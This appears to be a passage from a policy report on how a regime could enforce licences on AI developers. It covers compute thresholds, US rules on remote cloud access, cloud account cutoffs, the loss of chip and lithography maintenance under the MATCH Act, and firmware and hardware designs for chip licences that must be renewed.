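758 × (9.9 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations

The same calculation gives these figures for the rentals that Tan describes, if INF Tech's chips were as fast as B200s:

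| Rented chips | TPP | Operations in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 758 H100s (the threshold) | 12 million | 2.3 × 10²⁴ |
| INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips | 83 million | 1.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Tencent's 15,000 B200s | 540 million | 1.0 × 10²⁶ |

The largest training runs far exceed the threshold. Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The 758 chips would need more than 50 years to perform that many. Developers rarely publish figures for their newest models, but some of those models probably took more compute than Grok 4.

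Smaller runs can still produce capable models. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which compute as fast as H100s. A developer at the threshold could repeat that run in about five months. INF Tech's cluster could repeat it in about three weeks, although Tan considers the cluster orders of magnitude too small to train new frontier models. That is true of models on the scale of Grok 4, but a regime meant to cover models that need less compute would have to set a much lower limit.

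A developer with a cluster like Tencent's could also use the 90-day transition period for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, ten times the limit that proposals to regulate training typically set.

### Whether BIS may regulate a service

BIS regulates exports. In a 2009 advisory opinion, it concluded that a company providing computing capacity was not exporting, and so was not subject to its rules, because the company shipped nothing to the user. BIS repeated this view in 2014, and cloud companies organised their compliance around it.

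WilmerHale argues that the new rule appears to extend BIS's authority to a service, and questions whether the law allows all of it. The firm notes that BIS had urged Congress to pass a bill giving it authority over remote access, apparently because BIS thought it needed a change in the law. BIS also announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government.

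BIS's best argument is that the rule controls how a chip is used, which BIS has long had the power to do. Export law defines a transfer within a foreign country as a change in an item's end use or end user. If a chip in Malaysia is switched from serving a local bank to training a Chinese company's model, both have arguably changed, even if the chip never moves. This argument is weaker where a data centre has served the same Chinese customer all along. WilmerHale observes that the rule does not identify which existing prohibition requires such a data centre to get a licence.

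BIS also claims that some of these rentals were already illegal. It now says its 2023 licence requirement for chips exported "for an entity" based in China always covered data centres where a Chinese company remotely used more than half of the compute, and it advises violators to report themselves. The claim is hard to reconcile with guidance from May 2025, in which, according to Mondaq, BIS treated training for Chinese companies as a warning sign of possible weapons or military-intelligence use. It would have been odd for BIS to describe the training that way if it was already forbidden.

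In November, Nvidia told data centre operators that 51 percent of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies, according to *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* in Tom's Hardware. An operator could meet that condition and still rent thousands of chips to a single Chinese developer.

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, the bill that BIS wanted, by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 (Wise, 2026, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access*). The bill would let BIS require licences for remote access and punish violations. It would also cover data centres inside the United States, which the November rule leaves out. The Senate had not passed it by 18 November, and unless it does so before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to start again.

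The House and Senate versions cover different services. The Senate text covers only infrastructure services, in which the customer rents machines and runs its own software on them. IAPS warns that a barred developer could instead train a model on a managed platform, where the provider also runs the software, and wants the Senate to include such platforms. The House text seems broad enough to cover finished software, so it might let BIS control who can use American AI models.

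To cut off a single foreign developer, the US Treasury Department can also avoid the dispute by putting the company on its sanctions list, which forbids Americans to provide it with almost any service, including cloud computing in the United States. A Japanese or Malaysian provider has more freedom to ignore the list, though it may fear losing its American suppliers and banks. If the provider's own government belonged to the licensing regime, it could order the provider to close the developer's account.

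### The case for leaving the clouds open

Tan gives several reasons why Washington might have chosen to tolerate rentals. Chinese companies pay American suppliers and remain dependent on their technology, and intelligence agencies may learn something from what those companies run on American clouds. Tan also argues that the United States can use a cutoff only once, because if it cuts off Chinese companies early, they will build more capacity at home and there will be less to cut off in an emergency.

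This last argument matters most for enforcing an operating licence. A developer that rents most of its compute from foreign providers has a strong reason to obey a regime that can close its accounts in a day. The November rule gives Chinese developers a reason to leave those providers before any such regime exists. However, preserving the ability to cut off access would also have had a drawback, because the rentals helped these developers train stronger models in the meantime.

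### Accounts that providers have closed

No cloud company is known to have closed a frontier developer's account to enforce a licensing decision, but some have cut off other customers under legal or political pressure.

On 18 July 2025 the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner of which Russia's Rosneft owns 49 percent. Four days later, Microsoft suspended the company's email and other services. Nayara complained that it had lost access to its own data. It moved its email to the Indian provider Rediff and petitioned the Delhi High Court on 28 July. Microsoft restored the services by 30 July. India did not recognise the EU sanctions, and Microsoft had a large Indian business to protect.

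Microsoft acted more slowly against Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency. The Guardian and its partners reported on 6 August 2025 that the unit stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft commissioned a review, and on 25 September, seven weeks after the report, it disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services. By then, according to The Guardian, the unit had moved the data out of Microsoft's data centre in the Netherlands.

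American cloud providers took about two years to withdraw services from Russia. Amazon, Microsoft and Google stopped accepting new Russian cloud customers or suspended new sales in March 2022, soon after the invasion of Ukraine, but many existing customers kept their accounts. It was not until March 2024, after the EU had banned the supply of some business software, that Microsoft and Amazon told Russian companies they would lose access to a range of cloud products. By then, many Russian companies had moved to domestic providers such as Yandex.

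An American AI developer has also cut off customers on its government's orders. According to IAPS, the Commerce Secretary wrote to Anthropic in 2026 that it needed a licence to export its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to foreign nationals anywhere in the world, and Anthropic shut off access to the models. IAPS doubts that existing law allowed the government to control remote use in this way. The case suggests that a provider may obey an order before its legality is settled.

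The technical step was quick in these cases, and most of the delay came from deciding whether to act and how far to go. Contracts could add to the delay because Chinese customers have reserved much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia for five to seven years, as Tan notes. Katten advises data centre owners to include the right to suspend or end service in their contracts.

AI developers would find a cutoff harder to cope with than most of these customers did. Nayara could replace its email in days because many companies offer email. Tencent would have more trouble replacing 15,000 B200s, because American rules bar it from buying them and Chinese plants make too few comparable chips.

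Nayara's case also shows how a backing state could respond. A provider with offices and customers in that country would risk court orders, fines or the loss of its business there. Several governments could reduce this pressure by jointly ordering the cutoff, leaving the provider no choice.

### Hidden customers and small accounts

A provider can cut off a developer whose licence has been revoked only if it knows which accounts the developer is using. iFlyTek, a Chinese speech-recognition company on the US Entity List, rented access to Nvidia's A100 chips through third parties, according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*. Tan counts at least 11 state-linked Chinese entities that sought restricted American technology through cloud services in other countries. A customer can use a shell company to hide its owners and a virtual private network to hide its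 location.

Large rentals are harder to disguise. A customer that runs thousands of chips at full load for weeks leaves a record in the provider's bills, even if the provider never looks at the customer's data. Microsoft said it found evidence about Unit 8200 in its own business records, without reading the unit's files.

A developer could instead divide its work among many providers. If it rented one ordinary eight-chip server per account, it would need about 2,500 accounts to assemble 20,000 H100s. It could also rent slightly less than the November threshold from each of 27 unlinked data centres. If the developer connected the data centres to train one model, BIS might count them as linked, but each operator would see only its own part.

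Distance makes such training difficult, because the chips working on a model must constantly exchange results, and internet connections are far slower than the cables inside a data centre. Researchers have found ways to exchange results less often. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used such methods to train a model with 10 billion parameters on machines across three continents. The run used up to 112 H100s at a time, so it is weak evidence of whether the approach would work for a frontier model. Inference is much easier to divide, since each account can run its own copy of a finished model and serve a different group of users.

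Providers might catch more of these customers if they shared what they knew. The Cloud Security Act, a bill that two members of the House introduced in June 2026, would let them report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). The department could then notice when several providers had the same suspicious customer. But Tan, citing government auditors, writes that BIS already struggles to enforce the controls on hardware.

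### Data centres that the backing state can seize

The regime has much less control if the rented chips are inside the backing state. In China, domestic companies such as Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent run most of the cloud business. Amazon and Microsoft offer cloud services there through Chinese partners that operate the data centres, and in 2017 Amazon sold some of its equipment in Beijing to its partner. The Chinese government could order any of these operators to keep serving the developer.

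American licences for H200 chips rely on the Chinese buyer to screen out unauthorised remote users, according to the rule in the Federal Register. A Chinese cloud company may screen users to keep its supply of chips, but it could hardly refuse a developer that Beijing had told it to help.

Gulf states depend more on foreign operators. In Abu Dhabi, the Emirati company G42 is building a large data centre that OpenAI and Oracle plan to operate. If the Emirati government backed a developer whose licence had been revoked, the American companies could close the developer's account, but the government could take over the building.

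States have taken control of other foreign businesses. Russia put the local operations of Danone and Carlsberg under state management in July 2023. In March 2022, the newspaper Kommersant reported that Russian officials, worried about running out of data storage, were considering taking over computing equipment left behind by departing foreign companies.

A provider that expected a seizure could cancel the passwords and erase the encryption keys, which would make the stored data unreadable. The chips would still work, so government engineers could install new software and restart the cluster, perhaps within weeks if they had experience with similar machines, though they would have to run it without the provider's staff.

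## What happens when maintenance and spare parts stop?

Ending maintenance takes longer to work than closing a cloud account, but unlike a ban on chip sales, it can gradually reduce the computing power that a developer already owns. Suppliers can do this by withholding repairs and parts from the data centre that runs the chips. They can also withhold them from the factory that makes the chips, which reduces the supply of new ones. The factory matters only if the backing state makes its own AI chips, as China does.

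### What a data centre gets from its suppliers

An AI server typically holds eight chips, and its makers support it after the sale. They replace failed parts, usually under warranty, and issue firmware and drivers. Firmware is the software stored in the hardware that starts and controls it, and drivers are the programs the operating system uses to send work to the chips. Nvidia also sells much of the network equipment a cluster needs, such as switches, cables and the transceivers that turn electrical signals into light.

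A chip keeps working after its software support ends. The operator still has the firmware and drivers already installed but misses security fixes. Newer AI software may eventually need a newer driver. Nvidia offers most of its drivers as free downloads, so someone else could fetch them for a barred developer. Server firmware is harder to get because suppliers often reserve it for customers with support contracts.

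Replacement parts are the bigger problem. Many manufacturers, including Chinese ones, make fans, power supplies and cables, but only Nvidia can supply an Nvidia processor. When a stack of high-bandwidth memory fails permanently, the operator usually has to replace the processor packaged with it too.

Chinese companies already maintain Nvidia chips without Nvidia's help. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small firms in Shenzhen were repairing H100s and A100s, which US rules bar from China. One said it could repair up to 500 chips a month and had a test room with space for 256 servers. Such firms can repair fans and circuit boards but can't make a new processor.

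### How often AI chips fail

The best-known failure figures come from Meta, which trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024. In 54 days the run had 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours. Faulty chips caused 148 of them, and faults in high-bandwidth memory caused 72. If each of those 220 faults had destroyed a chip, Meta would have been losing about 9 percent of its chips a year. The true loss was probably lower, because restarting a machine clears many faults.

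Later studies cover longer periods. In a 2025 paper, Kokolis and colleagues, also at Meta, analysed 11 months of records from two research clusters with about 24,000 A100s between them. One cluster had 6.5 failures for every thousand days that a server ran, and the other had 2.3. At those rates, a cluster of 20,000 chips in 2,500 servers would have about 6 to 16 failures a day. The counts include network faults and other problems that don't damage the chips.

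Cui and colleagues (2025) studied two and a half years of records from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois with 1,056 A100 and H100 chips. Each H100 had memory errors 3.2 times as often as each A100, although the H100's other critical components were more reliable. They estimated that a much larger system would need about 5 percent spare capacity to cover failures.

Frequent failures need not hold up training if there are enough spare machines. ByteDance reported in 2025 that one of its training runs, on 9,600 chips, was doing useful work 97 percent of the time over three months. The company's software detected faulty machines, moved the work to standby servers and resumed from the latest checkpoint.

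None of these studies measured how many chips failed permanently, the figure that would matter most after a cutoff. The Llama 3 figures suggest a loss of several percent a year. At 6 percent, a 20,000-chip cluster would lose 1,200 chips in a year. That is fewer than the busiest Shenzhen workshop said it could repair in three months, though some failed chips are beyond repair.

### How swapping parts delays the loss

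Without spares, one dead chip can put a whole server out of use, because training software usually expects all eight. If 6 percent of chips fail in a year, independently of one another, the share of servers that still have eight working chips is:

0.94⁸ ≈ 0.61

The other 39 percent of servers have at least one dead chip, but most of their chips still work. If technicians move working chips from some of these servers into the others, about 94 percent of the original number of servers can run with all eight chips. The cluster then shrinks at roughly the rate at which chips die, which is much slower than the rate at which servers lose their first chip.

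Repairing machines with parts taken from other machines works less well on newer hardware. Nvidia's 72-chip racks mount several processors on one board, so a technician may have to remove working chips along with the dead one. Swapping also fails if another part, such as a network switch that only one company makes, runs out first. But a state-backed developer can get parts from beyond its own machines, since its government can order other data centres to give them up.

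Losing maintenance would add little to the effect of a sales ban in the first year. With world capacity doubling every nine months, a sales ban alone would cut the developer's share to about 40 percent of its former level in a year. If 6 percent of its chips also failed, its share would fall to about 37 percent of that level.

### Russian airlines without official parts

Russian airlines have kept a large fleet running without its makers' support since 2022. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the European Union and the United States banned the supply of aircraft and parts to it, and Airbus and Boeing stopped supporting the planes that carried most Russian passengers. Passenger numbers fell from about 111 million in 2021 to 95 million in 2022, partly because airports near Ukraine closed and foreign routes ended, but recovered to about 112 million by 2024.

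Russian airlines took parts from grounded planes and bought others through intermediaries. Reuters found in customs records that at least $1.2 billion worth of aircraft parts had reached them between May 2022 and June 2023, through countries such as the United Arab Emirates, Turkey and China. Aeroflot also sent an Airbus to Iran for repair.

The newest aircraft suffered most. In October 2024 the newspaper Kommersant reported that 34 of the 66 Airbus A320neo and A321neo planes in Russia were out of service. Many had Pratt & Whitney engines that needed a complex overhaul, which the airlines could not get in Russia.

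AI chips would be easier in some ways to run without support than airliners or lithography machines. A chip that fails in use endangers nobody, so a developer can run it until it breaks, and a smuggler can carry a replacement in a suitcase. Like airliners, identical chips exist in large numbers around the world, so resellers have plenty of stock. Lithography machines are far rarer, and their maker knows where it installed them.

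### What servicing a lithography machine involves

The Chinese chipmaker SMIC makes advanced processors on ASML's immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which shine a laser through a mask that carries the circuit pattern. A lens then shrinks the pattern onto a silicon wafer through a thin layer of water. Chinese chipmakers bought an estimated 343 of these machines between 2012 and early 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking*, but outsiders don't know how many are running.

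The machine has to print each pattern exactly on top of the last. In *The Lithography Loophole*, a report for the American Enterprise Institute, Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) explain that advanced chips like those SMIC makes go through more than 80 lithography steps. A DUV machine can't print the finest patterns in one exposure, so the dozen or so most demanding layers need two to four each. The model most common in China can align patterns to within 2.5 nanometres, about the width of a strand of DNA. Small shifts in temperature, wear in the moving stage that holds the wafer, or dirt in the water can spoil that alignment.

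ASML's engineers recalibrate the machine, replace worn parts, update its software and find the cause when it prints badly. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* describes this as constant work, for which ASML and the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff inside customers' factories. ASML's finance chief confirmed on an earnings call that the company had employees in Chinese plants, according to the market research firm TrendForce. When a laser wears out, they replace it, usually with one from Cymer, an ASML subsidiary in California, or from Gigaphoton in Japan.

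A factory's output of good chips depends on several things at once:

good chips = machines × hours running × wafers per hour × chips per wafer × yield

Without maintenance and spare parts, chipmaking machines stand idle for longer after each fault and produce more defective chips when they run. If the share of time that machines run falls from 90 to 70 percent, and yield (the share of finished chips that work) falls from 50 to 40 percent, these moderate drops together cut the output of working chips by 38 percent.

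### Where the estimate of 12 to 18 months comes from

*Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), an article on the Dutch technology news site IO+, states that without ASML's maintenance, yields at Chinese factories would degrade within 12 to 18 months. It gives no source for the figure.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) states in *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025) that a cutoff would significantly degrade China's machines "in just a year". It cites one unnamed semiconductor manufacturing expert, who said ASML needs to service its machines about every six months, but it doesn't explain how it got from that interval to a year. Fedasiuk and Torres repeat the six-month interval without giving a date for the decline.

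Some sources predict that chipmaking machines would become inoperable without servicing, which is a stronger claim than that their yield would slip, because a machine with slipping yield still makes chips. In 2024, Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government to ban ASML from servicing installed wafer tools in China* warned that a ban might make the advanced machines inoperable the following year. ChinaTalk mentions unnamed experts who think the tools would be inoperable within a year, but doubts it.

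None of these accounts cites a measurement of what happens to an immersion machine after ASML stops servicing it. The estimate of 12 to 18 months is an informed guess, and there are reasons to think the decline could take longer.

American toolmakers, including Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, have been unable to service advanced Chinese factories since 2022, yet those factories still make advanced chips. This is only partial evidence that factories can keep running without foreign maintenance, because Chinese companies make good substitutes for some of the etching and deposition tools that Applied Materials and Lam sell, but not for ASML's machines.

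Most of ASML's field engineers in China are Chinese and hired locally. ChinaTalk expects many would stay and do the same work for the factories at higher pay. They would lose access to ASML's newest software and to the specialists it sends from the Netherlands. TrendForce says factories could also stock up on parts in advance or hire outside repairers, though outsiders would struggle to replace precision components and proprietary software.

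According to ChinaTalk, nobody knows what would happen if maintenance and spare parts stopped, but parts would be a bigger problem than labour. The Chinese company Beijing RSLaser might supply lasers. A replacement lens would be much harder to find, since ASML's come from the German company Zeiss.

Most of China's immersion machines make memory or less advanced chips. If the government put AI first, it could also strip some of these machines for parts to keep SMIC's best production lines running. Makers of phones and cars would then run short of chips long before the developer whose licence had been revoked did.

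### Two chipmakers that lost their American engineers

Fujian Jinhua was a young state-backed company with a new memory plant worth about $5.7 billion. Its manufacturing process came from UMC, a Taiwanese chipmaker, and Micron accused both companies of stealing its designs. On 29 October 2018 the US Commerce Department announced it was adding Jinhua to the Entity List. Engineers from American toolmakers left the plant within days, and UMC suspended its work for the company. In January 2019 the Financial Times reported that Jinhua would halt production that March. A US judge acquitted Jinhua of economic espionage in February 2024, more than five years after it lost its suppliers.

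Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC) makes NAND flash, the type of memory that stores files in phones and laptops. In October 2022 new US rules required American companies and citizens to get a licence before supporting advanced Chinese chip plants, and American toolmakers again pulled out their staff within days. The Commerce Department added YMTC to the Entity List in December. The company reportedly laid off about a tenth of its workers, and state investors put in about $7 billion. YMTC kept making memory and improving it. In early 2025 TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart to study them, found a YMTC chip with about 270 layers of memory cells, compared with 232 in its most advanced product of 2022.

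Both companies had state backing, so money alone can't explain the difference. Jinhua lost its suppliers while it was still setting up its tools and learning to use them, and UMC, which understood the process, left at the same time. YMTC had a working factory, a process of its own and staff who had run it for years. It had also had time to prepare. Nikkei Asia reported in 2021 that the company had spent two years looking for ways to replace American suppliers.

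YMTC also kept some foreign support, because the Netherlands and Japan still let their companies service machines in Chinese factories. Its survival is therefore poor evidence of how an established chipmaker would cope if ASML and Tokyo Electron left too.

### The MATCH Act

American officials have been trying for years to get ASML's engineers out of China. In April 2024 they pressed the Dutch government to stop ASML from servicing advanced machines there. Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, replied that the company could still service them if it used no American parts, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML claims US ban on servicing China chipmaking tools will not hurt*. That August, van Gerven (2024), in *ASML faces more restrictions in China*, relayed a Bloomberg report that the Dutch would not renew ASML's licences to service its best DUV machines in China. But in December 2025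 CNAS wrote that ASML was still servicing machines there.

Members of Congress from both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in April 2026. A US House draft of the *MATCH Act* (2026) defines servicing broadly, to include calibration, repair, software updates, training and remote advice on how to fix a fault. Servicing equipment at a "covered facility" would require a licence, which officials would refuse as a matter of policy. The covered facilities include China's advanced chip plants and any plant belonging to SMIC, YMTC, Huawei, the memory maker CXMT or the chipmaker Hua Hong. The draft exempts existing advanced plants in China that foreign companies own and run.

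The draft would give allies 150 days to adopt the same controls, which could be extended once by 90 days. If they did not, the United States would apply its own controls to their companies, using the foreign direct product rule and a second rule that covers machines with any controlled American content. The law would expire after five years.

By December 2026 the sponsors had softened the bill's terms on servicing. Eastland reports, citing unnamed sources, that the bill will no longer ban companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines but will require them to get US permission. The April draft also required a licence, so the change is probably to the policy of refusing licences.

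Requiring permission for servicing may be more useful for enforcement than banning it. Officials could refuse service to a factory that supplied the barred developer, allow it elsewhere, and restore it when the developer complied. The risk, as the H200 approvals show, is that officials may grant permission for unrelated reasons. Refusals are also hard to limit to one developer, because the same factory makes chips for many customers. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* warns that suddenly ending servicing would reduce output at CXMT and YMTC and worsen the global memory shortage.

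### Dutch opposition and the EU blocking statute

The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, went to Washington in June 2026 to lobby against the bill. The Straits Times' *Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs targeting ASML sales* reports that he did not object to keeping sensitive technology out of the wrong hands, but said countries had to do so voluntarily. In November he told the Dutch parliament that he was working with the European Commission, Germany and France to stop the bill. He said that if it passed, he would ask Washington not to enforce it and would consider countermeasures.

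His government also has money at stake. ASML expects about 20 percent of its 2026 sales to come from China. Servicing and upgrading machines worldwide brought it €3.3 billion in the third quarter, more than a quarter of its revenue, according to *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that the service revenue at risk in China is usually estimated at $1 billion to $1.5 billion.

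A trade expert told Reuters that the European Union could respond with its blocking statute, according to *Готовим меры против США* (2026), an article on the Russian technology news site CNews. The EU adopted the statute in 1996 to counter American sanctions on Cuba, Libya and Iran. It forbids European companies to obey the foreign laws it lists, stops European courts from enforcing foreign judgments based on those laws, and lets companies sue for the damage they suffer. The EU would first have to add the MATCH Act to the list. A company could then ask the European Commission for permission to comply with the act if defying it would cause serious harm.

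The statute had little effect when the EU last extended it, in 2018, after the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran. Large European companies such as Total and Maersk pulled out of Iran anyway, because they had more to lose in America. ASML would face a similar choice, since it depends on American parts, including Cymer's lasers. Chinese decrees also let the authorities punish a foreign company severely if it abandons a contract because of another country's sanctions. Whatever ASML did, it could end up breaking the law in China, the United States or Europe.

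European governments have successfully resisted American restrictions before. ChinaTalk gives the example of 1982, when the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to carry on, and Reagan withdrew the order within months. ChinaTalk expects less resistance this time, because European leaders thought the pipeline was vital to their energy supply, while the MATCH Act threatens the income of a few companies.

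Sjoerdsma objects to American coercion, so that objection might not apply to an international regime that the Netherlands had joined. The Dutch government could then stop the servicing under its own law, and extraterritorial reach would not be an issue. It would still have to accept ASML's losses and any Chinese retaliation.

### Would a service ban drive China to copy the machines?

Critics of the bill argue that a service ban would backfire. IO+ reports that they expect Chinese chipmakers to take apart, modify and copy the machines they already have. A factory has little reason to dismantle a scanner that ASML keeps in good order, but it would have less to lose if it could no longer get the machine repaired. The ban would also give China a motive to end its dependence, and experienced engineers who had worked for ASML would be looking for jobs and could help it do so.

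CNAS argues that China already has a motive to build its own chip industry, since it has been trying to do so for over a decade. It adds that a service ban could slow the effort, because China has a limited number of skilled lithography engineers and would have to choose between assigning them to repair old machines and assigning them to develop new ones.

Taking a machine apart also reveals only some of what its maker knows. Engineers can measure a lens, but they can't tell from the glass how Zeiss polished and tested it. They then have to build copies that run around the clock with the same precision. The bank UBS estimates that China's own immersion machines are two to five years from high-volume manufacturing (The Next Web, *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade*).

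If the guess of 12 to 18 months is right, China's advanced production could be in decline for six months to four years before its own machines made up the loss. If local engineers and stockpiled parts kept ASML's machines going for three years, there might be no such decline. The critics' argument is stronger over the long run, because a threat to stop servicing ASML's machines is no longer effective once China can make and repair its own.

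## How would a chip that needs a renewed licence work?

A chip licence is a signed file that a chip would need to keep working. Such licences could stop a developer's own chips within days, whereas stopping chip sales, closing cloud accounts and ending maintenance would all leave most of those chips running, in some cases for years. Engineers call the scheme "offline licensing" because the chip can check the file without an internet connection.

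CNAS and RAND, another American research organisation, proposed the idea for AI chips in January 2024. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) compares the files to the product licences that unlock commercial software. It calls them "operating licenses", although each covers a single chip rather than a company. Knight (2024), in *Etching AI Controls Into Silicon Could Keep Doomsday at Bay*, reports that under the CNAS plan a government or international regulator could issue the licences and cut off access to AI training by withholding new ones.

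### Why silence is the off signal

The regime could instead try to send each chip a command to shut down, but the developer could easily keep the command from arriving. It could disconnect the data centre from the internet, shield the building against radio signals and inspect every file before loading it onto the chips. If the chips had come from smugglers, the regime would not know where to send the command.

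In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) designs the chip as a dead man's switch, so it works only if it has recently received permission. Disconnecting it doesn't protect the developer, because a data centre that receives no messages receives no renewals either. The issuer (the body that signs the licences) can enforce a revocation by refusing to sign new ones, without finding the chips or knowing what they are doing.

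A developer denied a renewal might try to forge one, but public-key cryptography makes that very hard. The issuer signs each licence with a private key, and the chip holds a matching public key that can check a signature but can't produce one, so taking a chip apart to read its key would not help the developer sign its own licences. The developer would have to steal the private key or defeat the chip's licence check.

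### A lock in the firmware

The simplest design needs no new hardware. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a lock that a manufacturer could add by updating the chip's firmware. Each licence is a small file that contains the chip's identity, a licence number, the issuer's signature and the number of clock cycles allowed (ticks of the timer that drives the chip's circuits).

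The lock works in five steps:

1. When the chip powers on, it checks that the manufacturer signed its firmware and that the version is no older than a minimum recorded in the chip. An owner therefore can't load altered firmware or go back to a version without the lock.
2. The chip looks in its memory for a licence. The licence must name that chip, carry a higher number than any the chip has used before, grant a sensible allowance (not a negative one, for example) and have a valid signature.
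3. If no licence passes, the chip sends an error message and does no computing.
4. If one passes, the chip records its number and adds the allowance to a meter.
5. The chip then works normally while the meter counts down. At zero it halts and looks for the next licence.

The licence file includes the chip's identity so that an owner can't run thousands of chips on one licence, and a licence number so that the owner can't run one chip on the same licence forever.

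Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles. He gives no clock speed, but an H100 runs at about 1.7 billion cycles a second, so the licence would last just under seven days:

10¹⁵ cycles ÷ (1.7 × 10⁹ cycles per second) ≈ 588,000 seconds ≈ 6.8 days

Training a model for 90 days on a cluster of 20,000 H100s would require 14 of these licences for each chip, or 280,000 in all. Software could handle most of the work. The owner would send the regulator a list of chip identities, and the manufacturer could deliver the signed files through its existing servers. For chips with no internet connection, the owner could apply by email and copy the files onto them. Petrie would leave the decision to grant or refuse licences to a regulator, because a manufacturer concerned about its reputation might avoid refusing them.

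In this version, a chip loses the rest of its licence when it powers off, which would be a small nuisance in normal use. At the failure rates Meta recorded in its research clusters, a 20,000-chip cluster would have 6 to 16 failures a day. If technicians had to turn off an eight-chip server each time, at most 128 chips a day would lose the rest of their licences. Even without failures, the cluster would use about 2,900 licences a day.

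The record of used licences is a bigger problem. If it were kept in ordinary flash memory, an owner could easily erase it and use a licence again. Petrie suggests using eFuses, tiny links that a chip can burn but never restore. Chips already use them to record the minimum firmware version. But a chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare fuses. If it had 100 and burned one per licence, weekly licences would use them up in less than two years. For the fuses to last five years, each licence would have to run for more than 18 days. The regime might have to accept longer licences than it wanted, because it didn't design the chips.

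Petrie also suggests a way to avoid the shortage. Each time the chip started, it could send the issuer a request containing random data and accept only a matching reply. It would then need no record of past licences.

### Thousands of locks in one chip

The firmware design has a single lock, so one successful attack on it unlocks the whole chip. Petrie's 2025 design instead spreads thousands of small circuits, which he calls security blocks, throughout the chip. Each block controls a simple but essential operation, such as adding numbers or sending packets of data left or right. The chip gives wrong results if even a few of its parts stop working, so an attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

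Each block generates a random 128-bit number, and the chip sends these numbers to the issuer, probably through the owner. If the issuer approves, it signs a licence for each number and sends the licences back. Each block checks the signature on its licence and adds to its allowance, which then falls by one with each operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops doing its part of the work.

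Each licence works with only one random number, so nobody can use it twice unless that number comes up again. If a million chips with 10,000 blocks each used two licences per block every day for five years, the chance that a new number would match any earlier one would be only about 1 in 10²⁵.

In the 2025 design, the allowance returns to zero whenever the chip powers off, so an owner can only build one up inside a running chip. This makes hoarding much harder than in the firmware design, where an owner could keep unused licence files on a disk for years.

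The drawback is that a chip can't restart without a new licence, so after a power cut every chip in a data centre would stand idle until the issuer replied. For a broken network link, Petrie suggests licences that last for days, satellite links and, if necessary, a courier with a storage device. But a long licence wouldn't help if the power failed too. Even a single server that restarted after a fault would need new licences, so a completely isolated data centre would have to send out requests several times a day.

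Petrie estimates that the blocks would take up about 0.5 percent of an H100, which has 80 billion transistors:

10,000 blocks × 40,000 transistors ÷ 80,000,000,000 transistors = 0.005

The arithmetic is right, though treating a share of the transistors as a share of the area assumes that the blocks are packed as tightly as the rest of the chip. The size of each block is less certain. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a feasibility study from the University of Chester, Ansari (2026) considers 40,000 transistors a tight budget once designers add protection against electrical tampering. But blocks three times as large would still use only 1.5 percent of the chip.

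The space the blocks take up is therefore a minor drawback. Fitting thousands of them into a chip's layout would complicate the design work, as Petrie acknowledges, and a flaw in the blocks could disable chips whose owners had done nothing wrong.

The number of messages could also cause trouble. Petrie puts the random numbers at roughly 10 kilobytes per chip, but a chip with 10,000 blocks would produce 160 kilobytes. A 20,000-chip cluster would then send out 3.2 gigabytes at each renewal, and the issuer would have to sign 200 million numbers. Computers can handle that, but the data centre's security staff may object. They try to keep outgoing traffic low so that nobody can smuggle out a model's weights, and stolen data would be easy to hide among random numbers.

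### What a licence could count and what happens when it runs out

Besides clock cycles, a licence could limit operations, energy, elapsed time, transfers to memory or traffic between chips, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). Many modern AI chips already measure several of these. Measuring more than one would make tampering easier to detect, because the readings should be consistent with each other.

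Counting operations would let the regime limit training directly. If each of 20,000 chips had an allowance of 5 × 10²⁰ operations, the cluster could perform at most 10²⁵ operations, the usual regulatory limit, before it needed new licences. But the count wouldn't show whether the chips were training a model or running one, because both consist mostly of the same calculations. Traffic between chips is a better sign of a large training run, though running a big model across many chips also produces it.

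An unlicensed chip could also slow down instead of stopping completely. Kulp and colleagues at RAND proposed limiting it to 1 percent of its normal performance. At that limit, a cluster of 20,000 H100s would work about as fast as 200 normal ones. That is far too slow to train a large model, so the limit would prevent training nearly as well as a full stop. But 200 chips' worth of compute is enough to run a few copies of a finished model, so a regulator worried about an existing model would want a full stop. Slowing the chips would still let the owner test the machines and retrieve data from them, which would make a mistaken refusal to renew a licence less harmful.

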